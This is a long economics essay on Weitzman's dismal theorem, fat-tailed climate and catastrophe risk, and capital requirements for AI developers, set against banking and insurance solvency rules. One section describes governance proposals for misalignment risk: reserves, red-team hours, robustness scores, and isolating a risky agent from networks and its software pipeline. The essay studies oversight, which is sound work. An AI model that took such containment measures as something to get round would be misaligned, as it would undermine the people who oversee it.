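
For any cap up to nearly 10°C, the thin-tailed exponential justifies more spending on prevention than the fat-tailed Pareto. The exponential makes moderate warming more likely, with a 22% chance of passing 3°C against 16% under the Pareto, and a low cap stops the Pareto's extreme outcomes from making up the difference. If marginal utility also triples when warming reaches the cap, the exponential justifies more spending only for caps up to about 6°C. Raising η to 3 narrows the range of caps for which this holds somewhat but does not eliminate it.

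Pindyck also tries an exponential with a mean of 3°C, the same as the Pareto's. By his formulas, the exponential then justifies more spending than the Pareto for any cap up to about 26°C, where under 4% of consumption remains. But this version more than doubles the chance of passing 4.5°C, to 22%, so it is more pessimistic in the middle of the distribution as well as thinner in the tail. The result supports his claim that the whole distribution matters, but it is weaker evidence that the shape of the tail doesn't matter.

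Pindyck overstates one consequence of the uncapped model. He says an infinite expected marginal utility means that society should sacrifice close to 100% of output to limit warming even slightly. His Pareto example is Nordhaus's model with k = 1/3, and at η = 2 its expected utility is finite even though its expected marginal utility is infinite. Utility is −(1 + T), which averages −4, and consuming a quarter of today's level for certain gives the same utility. Society would therefore pay at most 75% of its consumption to avoid all warming, even without any caps in the model. Under the exponential, expected marginal utility is only 13, but society would still pay up to 67%.

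### Bounded utility and low risk aversion

The axioms behind expected utility give a more basic reason for rejecting the infinity. Arrow and Priebsch (2014), in *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy*, point out that a gamble with infinite expected utility violates them. The axioms require that if someone prefers Z to Y, adding a small enough chance of another gamble to either option leaves that preference unchanged. But if a gamble X has infinite expected utility, Y combined with any chance of X, however small, beats Z. Similarly, Z combined with any chance of an infinitely bad gamble is worse than Y.

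Economists can restore consistency by excluding fat-tailed gambles or by bounding utility. Arrow and Priebsch bound utility, and propose several utility functions with both an upper and a lower limit. Under these functions, relative risk aversion rises with consumption instead of staying constant at η.

Utility can have a lower bound even when marginal utility has no upper bound. With η = 0.5, utility is twice the square root of consumption, so it never falls below zero, but its slope at zero is infinite. Arrow and Priebsch prove that marginal utility must become infinite at zero consumption if relative risk aversion is still above zero there. Pindyck's cap on marginal utility avoids this by making utility a straight line below the consumption level where the cap takes effect. A society at half that level would then be indifferent between staying there and tossing a coin for either the full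 level or nothing. People near starvation are unlikely to feel that way, although this matters less if all consumption below that level represents death.

*Expected utility and catastrophic consumption risk* (2016) derives the general conditions on the utility function that keep both expectations finite under heavy tails. Meeting such conditions does not guarantee a sensible policy. In *Expected Utility Theory and the Tyranny of Catastrophic Risks*, Buchholz and Schymura (2010) find that at plausible levels of risk aversion, a catastrophe of negligible probability can dominate the evaluation of a project, and that only implausibly low risk aversion would prevent this. But at low levels, the catastrophe loses all influence as its probability goes to zero, which they call "negligence" and also consider ethically unacceptable.

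If η is constant, the dividing line is at 1. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance of losing all consumption. With η = 0.5, society would pay about two millionths of its consumption to remove the risk. With η at 1 or above, it would pay any share short of everything, and Pindyck puts the usual estimates of η between 1.5 and 4. The functions that Arrow and Priebsch propose avoid this dividing line by letting risk aversion vary with consumption. They would still count as negligent, because under any bounded utility function a catastrophe's influence shrinks to nothing along with its probability. That seems a much less serious fault, since a large but finite penalty can give a one-in-a-million disaster considerable weight, and it is hard to see why a disaster with a probability of 10^(−1,000,000) should have any.

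Philosophers have a similar debate about fanaticism, the view that a tiny probability of a large enough stake should outweigh any ordinary good. Some would avoid fanaticism by bounding utility and others by ignoring very small probabilities. Critics argue that each remedy has unacceptable consequences.

### Weitzman's reply

Weitzman answered Nordhaus's 2009 paper in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, before Pindyck and the others had published. He cares little about the theorem's exact form, which he calls "somewhat arbitrary". He again answers the complaint about infinity by saying that a bound is easy to impose, but that the bound then largely determines the finite answer.

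Weitzman also argues that the tail that matters is that of the logarithm of total lost welfare, after the analyst has allowed for uncertainty about temperature, damage and utility together. A critic who wants a thin tail has to defend one for all three combined, not just for the utility function. Weitzman adds that Nordhaus uses constant relative risk aversion in all his own models. If that function becomes unreliable in extreme conditions, so do the results of those models.

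Nordhaus's DICE model treats the harm from warming as a percentage of output, so a richer society can make up for it fairly easily with more goods. Weitzman considers a version that subtracts the harm from utility separately, which makes it harder to compensate for. Putting an equivalent function into DICE makes the optimal emission cuts significantly deeper, even without any uncertainty and therefore without fat tails. The two versions can match for modest warming, where the data are, so the data do little to help an analyst choose between them.

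Nordhaus warned that anyone who accepted the theorem would "dissolve in a sea of anxiety" over countless infinitely bad possibilities. Weitzman calls this guilt by association, since he counts only about half a dozen serious candidates besides climate change. Pindyck later made the worry more concrete. If there were 12 possible catastrophes and society would pay 10% of output to avoid each one on its own, the total would be 120% of output. Society must therefore be willing to pay less for each when it considers them together. This is a good reason not to add up separate estimates, even for a short list of threats.

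Pindyck's model shows where Weitzman's main point holds. Under the Pareto distribution, lowering the floor from 1% to 0.1% of today's consumption raises expected marginal utility from 63 to 298, and lowering the floor further would raise it more. Under the exponential distribution, it stays at 13. Weitzman is therefore right about strong tail dominance, where a finite answer reflects the chosen bound. Where Nordhaus's conditions hold, any sufficiently low bound gives nearly the same answer, so the objection no longer applies.

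Weitzman says that a policymaker who thinks a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed model equally likely to be right should lean towards the fat-tailed one, because its consequences are so much worse. A homeowner would likewise insure against fire if one of two equally credible experts advised it. The same numbers show that how much this advice matters depends on how marginal utility is bounded. If it is capped at 10°C, the choice of model makes little difference, since the two give 12.8 and 12.6. With a consumption floor at 0.1% of today's level, the two models' average is about 155, and nearly all of it comes from the fat-tailed Pareto model.

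Nordhaus and Pindyck are right that the infinity comes from a utility function nobody should follow literally. But when η = 2 and the multiplier is 1, Pindyck's cap works the same way as Weitzman's floor, so the two disagree mainly about where to set the limit. Weitzman thinks λ is uncertain by at least a factor of ten. A tenfold change in λ moves the fat-tailed answer about fivefold in Pindyck's model, and it moved the floor's contribution about twentyfold in the earlier example with four observations. Nobody can defend a single figure on that evidence, but a policymaker can check whether a decision holds up at both ends of the range.

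## The reply that an unbounded expected cost does not tell society what to do

A critic could accept Weitzman's fat tail and his utility function and still object that his theorem recommends nothing. Nordhaus points out that it contains no policies. To add one, let a be the share of today's consumption that society spends on prevention, and let q(c; a) be the probability density of future consumption c when it spends that much. Expected welfare is then

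V(a) = U(1 − a) + β ∫ U(c) q(c; a) dc,

and the best level of spending satisfies

U′(1 − a) = β ∫ U(c) (∂q/∂a) dc,

where U′ is marginal utility. The integral in V(a) weights each outcome by its probability. The integral in the second equation weights it by how much a little more spending would change that probability. An outcome that no spending can make more or less likely drops out of the second equation, however much it contributes to the first.

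Nordhaus gives the example of asteroids. The very largest strikes might account for most of the expected cost, but if nothing can prevent them, they are irrelevant to how much society should spend on stopping smaller ones. At the other extreme, if a policy could prevent warming altogether, the fat tail would exist only if society did nothing, and the theorem would give a strong reason to act. Nordhaus concludes that a tail's effect on expected welfare has no particular relation to its effect on the best policy.

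### The price of the first unit

Weitzman measures the stakes by E[M], the price of one certain unit of future consumption. Karp (2009), in *Sacrifice, Discounting and Climate Policy*, argues that this price is almost irrelevant to cost-benefit analysis and credits the economists John Horowitz and Andreas Lange with identifying the misunderstanding. The price applies only to the first, infinitely small unit. Once people in the ruined future have received something, the next unit is worth less to them.

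A two-state example with invented numbers shows how quickly the price can fall. Suppose that consumption a century from now will be the same as today's, except for a one-in-a-million chance that it drops to one hundred-thousandth of that level. (Nobody could live on so little. As with Weitzman's floor, the figure stands for how bad society considers the end to be.) Let η be 2 and discount future utility at 1% a year, so that β = 0.37. In the disaster an extra unit is worth 10 billion times as much as today, and the price of the first certain unit is

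0.37 × (1 + 0.000001 × 10,000,000,000) ≈ 3,700.

If society sends 0.01% of its consumption to the future, the next unit sent is worth about 31 units of present consumption. At 0.075%, the next unit is worth about 1, the same as the unit society gives up, so society should stop there. That transfer removes nearly 99% of the expected utility loss from the disaster.

Karp's example has a 5% chance that consumption falls to zero, which makes the price of the first unit transferred infinite. The best transfer is still only about 13% of today's consumption with a 1% discount rate, and about 22% with a rate close to zero. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, proves that a best transfer always exists in this setting. As the transfer grows from nothing to everything, the benefit of another unit falls steadily from infinity to a finite amount, and its cost rises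 steadily from a finite amount to infinity. The two are therefore equal at exactly one point, which is the best transfer.

The same example casts doubt on Weitzman's claim that catastrophic risk matters more than the discount rate. Karp compares how much the best transfer changes when the discount rate or the probability of disaster changes by the same proportion. With a 5% chance of disaster, the discount rate has the larger effect whenever it is above 0.74% a year. At a discount rate of 0.1% a year, the probability has about six times the effect. In the one-in-a-million example, removing the discount would raise the best transfer from 0.075% of consumption to about 0.63%.

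Even critics of the theorem can confuse the price of one unit of future consumption with the total that society would pay. In *Cheering Up the Dismal Theorem*, McKitrick calculates a price of 0.133 per unit when warming might destroy up to 95% of consumption, and he describes this as a willingness to give up 13.3% of current income. The total would instead depend on how many units society bought and how the price fell as it bought them.

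### Sacrifices that might not reach the disaster

Karp's argument relies on a transfer that arrives for certain, even in the disaster. Few real precautions work like that. Horowitz and Lange (2014), in *Cost–benefit analysis under uncertainty*, find that society should spend only a finite amount wherever Weitzman's price applies. For investments in general, they say, the analyst must consider marginal utility and the return on the investment together, in each possible future. If R is the return on a small investment, its value is

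β × E[U′(C) × R].

In the two-state example, an investment that returns one unit in either state is worth 3,700, while one that returns a unit only in the normal future is worth 0.37. McKitrick gives the extreme case of an asteroid that is certain to end all life. He says people would pay nothing for insurance against it, because no one would be left to collect.

Millner considers a guaranteed transfer especially unrealistic for climate change, because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere so long that a catastrophe remains conceivable under a wide range of policies. He therefore lets spending change the distribution of future consumption, as in the equations above, and finds that the theorem can apply again. If the second integral is finite at every level of spending, there is an ordinary best policy. If it becomes finite only once spending passes some level d, society should spend at least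 d. If it is infinite at every level, no policy short of giving up everything satisfies the condition.

Which case applies depends on how fast the probability of high temperatures falls, how steeply damage rises and how large η is. Millner combines a fat-tailed distribution of climate sensitivity from earlier research with the damage function in Nordhaus's DICE model, and finds that the integral is infinite if η is above 1.5. With a steeper damage function estimated by Weitzman, the threshold drops to 1.15. With the DICE function and η above 1.5, the model still yields a definite recommendation despite the infinite integral, which is that the best policy must keep carbon dioxide below twice its pre-industrial level.

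But Millner's result also requires that spending makes the tail thinner. His integral multiplies each extreme outcome by the rate at which extra spending thins the tail. If that rate is zero, the extreme outcomes drop out of the calculation, as unstoppable asteroids do. Millner has shown that the theorem can matter for policy, but whether it does depends on what prevention achieves at very high temperatures, which he says existing research doesn't establish.

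The two-state example shows why the kind of precaution matters so much. The table shows progressively lower levels of consumption in the disaster, with the disaster's probability fixed at one in a million. The middle columns give the most society would pay out of today's consumption to remove the risk or halve its probability.

| Consumption in the disaster (today = 1) | Price of the first certain unit | Most it would pay to remove the risk | Most it would pay to halve the risk | Best certain transfer |
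|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 3,700 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 0.075% |
| 0.000001 | 370,000 | 27% | 16% | 0.076% |
| 0.0000001 | 37 million | 79% | 65% | 0.076% |

Karp is right about the last column. The best transfer hardly changes, even though the price rises ten-thousandfold from the top row to the bottom. But if society can't send help into the disaster and can only make it less likely, the amount worth paying rises from 1.8% of consumption to 65%. The answer then depends on how bad society considers the end to be, which Weitzman said nobody could estimate well. The objection to using the price of a certain unit therefore succeeds, but it removes Weitzman's difficulty only for precautions that still work after the disaster happens.

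The same distinction applies to a capital requirement. Money that a firm sets aside is like Karp's transfer as long as it can compensate people after a disaster. If the disaster leaves nobody to compensate, or nothing for the money to buy, only spending that makes the disaster less likely helps.

### Learning and later correction

In the models so far, society chooses only once. In practice it can spend a little now and more later if the evidence turns out badly, which weakens the case for large precautions today. How much depends on how quickly people can rule out the worst outcomes.

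Kelly and Tan (2013), in *Learning and Climate Feedbacks*, study this in a model of the world economy. The planner's beliefs about the strength of the climate's feedbacks follow a normal distribution, which the feedback formula that Weitzman also used turns into a fat-tailed distribution for climate sensitivity. Each year the planner observes the global temperature, which random weather shifts by about 0.11°C, and updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule. Kelly and Tan cut off warming at 26.8°C, which keeps the cost of the risk finite.

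They define the tail as any sensitivity at least 1.5°C above the current best estimate. Initially this is 4.26°C or more, which has a probability of about 17%. On average, the planner can reject the tail after 9 to 15 years, depending on the confidence required, or after 16 to 24 years if the model includes a slowly warming ocean. Estimating the sensitivity to within 5% takes about 80 years. The planner can reject the tail sooner because each ordinary year is evidence against extreme values, so learning how likely a catastrophe is doesn't require waiting for one.

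Being able to learn roughly halves the precaution worth taking now. Compared with certainty, uncertainty lowers the best current level of emissions by 38% and raises the best carbon tax by $22.94 a ton if the planner can't learn, but by only 19% and $8.84 if the planner can.

Hwang, Reynès and Tol (2017), in *The effect of learning on climate policy under fat-tailed risk*, reach a similar conclusion with another model of fat-tailed climate sensitivity. In their model, the decision-maker's uncertainty shrinks towards zero as information accumulates, and the prospect of learning lowers the optimal effort to cut emissions. It lowers that effort more when the tail affects policy more, so learning offsets part of the tail's influence.

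According to Kelly and Tan, Weitzman answered that the climate has too much inertia for learning to matter much to near-term policy. If the news is bad, society can't quickly remove the greenhouse gases it has already emitted. Nordhaus replied that severe warming should be evident in the data within 50 years, early enough to reduce concentrations. Kelly and Tan's simulations support Nordhaus's view. When the true sensitivity is 5°C, the planner brings emissions to within 1% of the ideal level in 14 years, then keeps them slightly below it until year 53 to make up for the early excess.

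Unlike a real planner, though, that planner knows how variable the weather is, how the climate model works and how much damage each degree does. Weitzman's theorem assumes the spread is unknown, so Kelly and Tan have removed much of the uncertainty that produces his result. The planner also learns most slowly when the true climate sensitivity is highest, and at very high sensitivities needs 90 years or more to rule out still higher ones. In their equations the planner learns faster on a warmer planet, so some of the information arrives only with the warming. Kelly and Tan add that learning could be slower for other dangers, such as sea-level rise from melting ice sheets. If a disaster gave no gradual warning, there might be no chance to correct course.

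### Several catastrophes at once

Money spent on preventing one catastrophe is no longer available for preventing another. Suppose society faces five separate risks like the one in the middle row of the table, and can remove each for 15% of today's consumption. Each removal is worthwhile on its own, because society would pay up to 27% for it. But removing all five would take 75% of consumption, and each payment lowers utility more than the last because less consumption is left. Each removal raises utility by 0.37. Paying for the first lowers utility by 0.18, the second by 0.25 and the third by 0.39, so society should remove two of the risks and leave the other three in place.

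Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck show in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that society should not necessarily avert every catastrophe, even if the benefit of averting each one exceeds its cost.

Weitzman's list of about half a dozen serious threats makes the problem smaller, but the example works with only five risks. The separate analyses he proposes can also be useless when the stakes have no limit. Suppose there were seven such risks and utility fell to minus infinity in each disaster. Society could afford to remove at most six, and its expected utility would be minus infinity whichever ones it chose. To rank the options, it would need a finite value for each disaster or a direct comparison of their probabilities.

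A precaution can also create a new danger. For instance, some proposals to cool the planet would spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, which might have severe side effects. In the two-state example, a precaution that removes a one-in-a-million risk but adds a one-in-ten-million risk of the same disaster keeps 90% of its benefit. If the new risk were two in a million, the precaution would do more harm than good even if it cost nothing. Without a bound on utility, expected welfare is minus infinity with or without the precaution, so society cannot use the theorem to decide whether to take it.

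An analyst can compare such options by cutting off both distributions at the same extreme outcome, seeing which option does better, and then moving the cutoff further out. Millner mentions a rule of this kind for cases where expected welfare has no finite value. The rule tends to favour the option with the thinner tail, but the analyst has to know which option that is. New precautions have short records, so by Weitzman's test of experience and prior understanding, their advocates would also have to explain why the tail can be ignored.

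## The case for making AI developers hold capital against extreme losses

A court can order a company to pay for all the harm it has done, but the victims can collect only what the company owns. A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay for all the harm it may cause, which leaves others to bear the rest. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analyzed how this affects incentives. One of his examples is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in damage. An accident would cost the utility at most $100 million, so it may build a plant that isn't worth the risk and then spend too little on running it safely.

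In symbols, let x be spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, h the harm and y the firm's assets. The best level of care for society minimizes

x + p(x) × h.

Under strict liability, a firm must pay for any harm it causes, careless or not. A firm that simply minimizes its expected costs will then minimize

x + p(x) × min(y, h).

A firm whose assets are smaller than the harm it could cause stops spending on care too early. Shavell proves that firms with very few assets take no care and that care then rises with assets. The problem is milder under a negligence rule, where a firm that has taken proper care owes nothing, but courts must then know what proper care is. Voluntary insurance doesn't solve the problem either. Someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm has less reason to buy full cover, because seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses they would never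 have borne.

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, applies this argument to AI developers. As a benchmark, he cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and he warns that someone might use AI to deploy a worse virus. A developer able to pay $100 billion would cover 0.6% of such a loss, and one able to pay $1 trillion about 6%. A high stock-market valuation would add little to what a developer could pay, since its shares would probably lose much of their value after the disaster.

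A capital requirement addresses the problem before any harm occurs. It puts more of the owners' money at risk and leaves something for victims to claim. If the requirement falls when a model is safer, developers also have a reason to make their models safer. Friedman argues that a developer that spends more on safety by itself risks losing ground to its rivals, but a capital requirement would bind them all at once. It would also let developers choose their own precautions, and they usually understand their systems better than regulators do. Similar rules are common elsewhere. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) lists drivers, builders, banks and firms that transport hazardous waste among those who must show that they have enough assets or insurance.

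### Two proposals modelled on Basel III

Basel III, the international banking standards drawn up after the 2008 financial crisis, uses risk weights that require a bank to hold more capital against a risky loan than against a safe one. Two proposals adapt this idea to AI, but only one involves money.

An informal proposal by a former investment-bank trader would make each AI laboratory hold a reserve in proportion to the risk of misalignment, in which its models behave in ways their developers did not intend. The reserve would be a percentage of revenue from tokens, the units of text that laboratories charge for. A specialized model would need 1–3% if formal methods could verify more than 80% of its outputs. A general model that had passed standard evaluations and outside testing would need 5–10%. A highly capable model whose reasoning nobody could verify would need 20–35% or more. These percentages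 are illustrative, and setting them would require measures of misalignment that are hard to game, which don't yet exist.

The proposal ties the reserve to token revenue rather than to an estimate of possible losses. A laboratory with $10 billion in token revenue would hold $3.5 billion at the 35% rate, or about 0.02% of the COVID-19 benchmark.

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows the structure of Basel III but replaces the money with operational controls. The system would cover models that laboratories use internally, and would start as a voluntary pilot. Its first measure, effective compute-at-risk, is

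training compute × autonomy × reach,

where autonomy and reach are scores from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed systems in the industry. The second is a count of red-team hours, the time that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. An hour counts for more if the tester is independent of the laboratory and has deeper access to the model. The third is a robustness score from 0 to 1 for how consistently the model behaves safely under adversarial prompts and in long tasks.

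Mehta gives the example of an invented research agent. It took 3 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train and scores 0.70 for autonomy and 0.15 for reach, so its compute-at-risk is 3.15 × 10²⁵. Because the laboratory has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, the regulator uses the top of each uncertainty range, 0.85 and 0.25. This raises the compute-at-risk to 6.4 × 10²⁵ and puts the agent in the strictest tier. Testers have logged 1,680 hours, which count as 588 after weighting, below the minimum of 1,000. The robustness score is 0.62, also below its minimum of 0.75. The laboratory must then isolate the agent from most of the network, stop it from writing to the company's software pipeline until an independent audit, add no users or tools, and pay for an outside evaluation.

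The method works even if the average loss is infinite, because no step in this calculation uses that average. But it provides no compensation for victims, and its thresholds, which Mehta calls illustrative, have no stated connection to the size of any loss. Mehta concedes that the comparison with banks has other limits. Auditors can check a bank's balance sheet, and markets continually reprice its risk. A central bank can lend to a bank whose buffers fail, but nobody can do anything comparable once a misaligned system has spread.

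Some existing duties on AI developers are operational rather than financial. Mehta summarizes the EU AI Act's obligations for the most powerful general-purpose models as evaluation, adversarial testing and reporting serious incidents.

### What a confidence level promises

A capital requirement has to specify how large a loss the firm must survive. Financial regulators do this with a confidence level and a time period. Under Solvency II, the EU's regime for insurers, the requirement equals the 99.5% value-at-risk (VaR) over one year, according to *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement* in the rulebook of EIOPA, the EU insurance authority. An insurer that holds exactly that much has a one-in-200 chance of losing more within the year, if its model is right.

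According to *The Swiss Solvency Test* (2018), by the Swiss regulator FINMA, an insurer must come through a "once-in-a-century negative event" financially unscathed. Swiss Re, a reinsurer that applies the test, gives the measure in *Methodology and valuation* as 99% expected shortfall (ES) over one year, which is stricter than 99% value at risk (VaR).

For market risk, banks use 97.5% ES, which they first calculate over 10 days and calibrate to a year of market stress (Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*). This is almost the same as 99% VaR for a normal distribution (2.34 standard deviations against 2.33), but 63% higher than 99% VaR for a Pareto loss with α = 1.5. For the risk that borrowers default, the same standard requires 99.9% VaR over one year.

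Basel II, the previous version of the standards, also applied a 99.9% level to operational risk, which covers losses from fraud, lawsuits and failed systems. Mignola wrote in *Uphill struggle* that it was impossible to assess annual losses at that level. The Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk*, the current standard, replaces the banks' own models with a standardized approach.

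The table applies each measure to the Pareto loss from the first section, in millions of dollars. The loss is assumed to be a developer's total for one year, and Basel's shorter horizon is ignored.

| Tail index α | 97.5% ES (Basel market risk) | 99.5% VaR (Solvency II) | 99% ES (Swiss test) | 99.9% VaR (Basel default risk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.6 | 14.1 | 20 | 31.6 |
| 1.5 | 35.1 | 34.2 | 64.6 | 100 |
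| 1.1 | 315 | 124 | 724 | 534 |
| 1 | Infinite | 200 | Infinite | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | Infinite | 40,000 | Infinite | 1 million |

The strictest standard at α = 2 is Basel's 99.9% VaR, but at α = 1.1 it is the Swiss one. (Alternatives to ES, for the rows where it is infinite, have their own literature.)

A confidence level applies to one firm in one year. If ten developers each held exactly the 99.5% VaR and their losses were independent, the chance that at least one of them lost more than its capital would be about 5% each year and 63% over 20 years.

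Nobody can check the higher confidence levels against experience. A bank would need about a thousand years of results to expect one loss above its 99.9% VaR, and the Basel Committee accepts that robust direct testing at that level "will not be possible". It tells banks to rely more on stress tests and scenarios, and not to limit them to events that have already happened. AI developers have a much shorter record than banks, so they would have to rely on scenarios even more. For market risks that a bank can't model, the committee requires a stress scenario that the bank's supervisor accepts, and if the bank can't produce one, it must assume the maximum possible loss. That rule would be harder to apply to AI developers because they have no agreed maximum loss.

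### Losses beyond the firm's capital

Capital rules limit how often a firm fails, but someone else must bear whatever the firm can't pay. If a firm holds capital K, the average of that excess over all years, counting years without any as zero, is the area under the exceedance curve to the right of K. For the Pareto loss, with K at least 1, this is

E[excess] = ∫_K^∞ x^(−α) dx = K^(1−α)/(α − 1), for α > 1.

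The total expected loss is α/(α − 1), so the share beyond the firm's capital is K^(1−α)/α. The firm's expected cost is the rest of the area, 1 + ∫₁^K x^(−α) dx, which equals 1 + ln K when α = 1. In the next table, K is the 99.9% VaR, again in millions of dollars.

| Tail index α | Capital K | Firm's expected cost | Expected loss beyond K | Share beyond K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.6 | 1.97 | 0.03 | 1.6% |
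| 1.5 | 100 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 6.7% |
| 1.1 | 534 | 5.7 | 5.3 | 49% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 7.9 | Infinite | n/a |
| 0.5 | 1 million | 1,999 | Infinite | n/a |

The firm in every row has the same one-in-a-thousand chance of ruin in a given year, but other people bear 1.6% of the expected loss in the first row and about half of it in the third. A supervisor who looked only at the confidence level would miss this difference. When α is 1 or less, the expected loss beyond the firm's capital K is infinite, however large K is.

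The incentive problem is worst in the row for α = 1. Society's expected loss is infinite, but a firm with $1 billion of capital expects to pay only $7.9 million a year. The capital requirement would have to rise to $2.7 trillion to double that expected cost. Shavell's utility ignores only the part of a known loss that exceeds its assets. With a heavy enough tail, even a very rich firm ignores nearly all of the expected loss.

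### Whether partial capital still helps

Defenders of capital rules can reply that a requirement doesn't have to cover the worst case to be worth having. Suppose the chance of a disaster is inversely proportional to what a developer spends on safety. The developer's best spending is then proportional to the square root of what it stands to lose. If its capital rises from $10 billion to $40 billion, it spends twice as much and the chance of disaster halves. This would be a large benefit, even though $40 billion is only 0.25% of a $16 trillion loss. (A developer that had to pay the full $16 trillion, and could, would cut the chance a further twentyfold.)

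Shavell's 2005 paper gives this reply some formal support. He asks what minimum assets a state should require when it can't observe how much care people take, and proves that the best requirement is always below the full harm. Setting it slightly below the full harm lets in some people whose activity is worth more than the harm it risks, and they still have almost enough at stake to behave well. In one example, the harm is 100 and a precaution costing 2.49 cuts its probability from 15% to 10%. Someone with assets of 50 takes the precaution because it saves 2.5 in expected liability, while someone with assets of 20 would save only 1 and doesn't take it. A requirement of 50, half the harm, therefore admits only people who will take proper care.

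But assets are fixed in that model, so the requirement only keeps out the people with the least to lose and has no effect on how carefully the others behave. Firms, however, can raise money, and Shavell notes that this makes a higher requirement worthwhile. He cites earlier work by the economist Pitchford in which owners respond to an asset requirement by investing more, which leads the firm to take more care. A developer might instead shield its assets from liability, for example by putting a risky model in a subsidiary. A developer that already held more than the required amount would have no new reason to be careful.

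Asset requirements can also exclude operators whose activity is worth more than its expected harm. In 1986 Shavell gave the example of a chemical plant that might cause losses of several million dollars but whose expected loss is about $100,000. Requiring $2 million in assets would shut out some operators who were willing to pay the $100,000. Shavell's objection, like his 2005 proof, compares an activity's benefit with its expected harm. If the expected harm is infinite, no benefit is large enough to justify the activity, and the model implies a ban instead of a level of capital.

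Shavell's model also treats harm as a single fixed sum, so firms can only make an accident less likely. When losses vary in size, some precautions make the worst losses smaller. For example, if losses follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.1, a precaution that costs $1 million a year and caps losses at $10 billion reduces society's expected loss by about $4 million a year. A firm holding capital equal to the 99.9% VaR, $534 million, would save nothing, because a $10 billion loss would ruin it and so would a $100 billion one. Even with $100 billion of capital, the firm would save only about $0.8 million a year and would still refuse the precaution. It would need about $180 billion of capital for the precaution to pay for itself. Partial capital therefore gives a firm good reason to prevent accidents in general, but no reason to limit how far a loss exceeds its capital.

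Compulsory insurance could put more money behind each developer, but Shavell finds that its effect depends on what insurers can see. If they can observe care, they can charge careless firms more, and insurance does better than a capital rule. If they can't, it may do worse. Someone with $200,000 who faces a possible $1 million judgment, and pays a $30,000 premium for $500,000 of cover, has only $170,000 left to lose and takes less care. Insurers may struggle to judge how carefully a laboratory trains and tests a model, which favours capital. In any case, unlimited cover has no fair price when the expected loss is infinite, so an insurer would also stop at some limit. (Pools and shared liability try to extend that limit.)

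A capital rule can also reward precautions against the largest losses by lowering the requirement for firms that take them. In the token-revenue proposal, a laboratory with $10 billion of revenue would free $3 billion of capital if it moved from a 35% rate to a 5% rate. If holding capital costs it 10% a year more than the capital earns, the move would save $300 million a year. In the Pareto example with α = 1, lowering capital from $3.5 billion to $500 million cuts the firm's expected liability from $9.2 million to $7.2 million. The lower rate is by far the larger incentive, and a regulator could offer it for precautions that limit losses the firm would never have to pay.

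Measuring risk matters more than the amount of capital. Banks have lowered their requirements by choosing favourable assumptions for their own models, according to Mehta, and the Basel Committee responded by requiring that the risk-weighted assets banks calculate be at least 72.5% of the standardized figure. AI laboratories would also have a motive to choose favourable assumptions, and regulators have no tested standardized figure to use as a floor. If regulators could measure the danger well enough to set capital requirements, they could also restrict dangerous models directly, as Mehta proposes.

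## The case for quantile and range measures when expected shortfall is infinite

The Swiss solvency test and Basel's rule for market risk both use expected shortfall (ES), which is infinite when a loss has a tail index (α) of 1 or less. One response is to switch to a measure that is finite for every loss. Chen and Wang name two, value at risk (VaR) and range value at risk (RVaR). Both rely on quantiles, the loss levels that correspond to stated probabilities. Supporters add that quantiles are easier to estimate and check than averages of extreme losses. Critics object that these measures can leave out ruinous losses, and that a firm can arrange its affairs so that they do.

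### Why expected shortfall cannot be repaired

The usual alternatives to ES are convex risk measures, which also take infinite values on losses with an infinite mean, as Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2024) note in *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models*. Under a convex measure, a blend of two positions never counts as riskier than the weighted average of the two. Regulators like this property because it means that diversification never raises a capital requirement.

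A regulator facing the Pareto loss with α = 1 has to give up either convexity or a finite capital requirement. This applies to any risk measure that depends only on the distribution of losses, never falls when losses rise, and values a guaranteed loss of $5 million at $5 million. If such a measure is convex, a portfolio of small equal shares in many independent copies of the loss, each capped at c, counts as no riskier than a single capped copy. The portfolio's total is almost certain to be close to the capped mean, so its value under the measure must be about that mean, given a mild continuity condition. A single capped loss therefore has a value of at least the capped mean, and the uncapped loss has a value at least as high. The capped mean is 1 + ln c, which grows without limit as c rises, so the value of the uncapped loss cannot be finite.

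The problem is easy to miss in practice because ES calculated from a sample is always finite, though it grows with the size of the sample. In a sample of n losses, the kth largest should lie near (n/k)^(1/α). With α = 1, the average of the worst 1% is then about $290 million in a sample of 1,000, $750 million in a sample of 100,000 and $1.2 billion in a sample of 10 million. A firm that simulated 1,000 scenarios would hold less than half as much capital as an identical firm that simulated 100,000, and neither figure would approximate the true ES, which is infinite.

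Analysts often check whether a standard power-law model fits the tail by plotting the average excess over a threshold against the threshold and looking for a straight line. Chen and Wang point out that this check also fails when the mean is infinite. They recommend that analysts who can't rule out an infinite mean use methods based on the ranking of losses instead of their averages.

### Median shortfall and range value at risk

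Median shortfall is the median of the losses beyond VaR, whereas ES is their mean. Half of the worst 1% of losses lie above the 99.5% VaR, so the 99% median shortfall equals the 99.5% VaR. More generally, median shortfall at level p equals VaR at level (1 + p)/2. Solvency II requires the 99.5% VaR, which is equivalent to requiring a 99% median shortfall.

Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010), in *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, proposed RVaR, which averages VaR between a lower level p and an upper level q:

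RVaR = 1/(q − p) × ∫_p^q VaR_u du.

As q falls towards p, RVaR approaches VaR, and as q rises towards 1, it approaches ES. For the Pareto loss, the integral gives

α = 1: RVaR = ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]/(q − p)

α = 0.5: RVaR = 1/[(1 − p)(1 − q)].

The table compares the measures, in millions of dollars.

| Tail index α | 99% VaR | 99% median shortfall | RVaR, 99% to 99.9% | RVaR, 99% to 99.99% | 99% ES |
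|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 14.1 | 15.2 | 18.2 | 20 |
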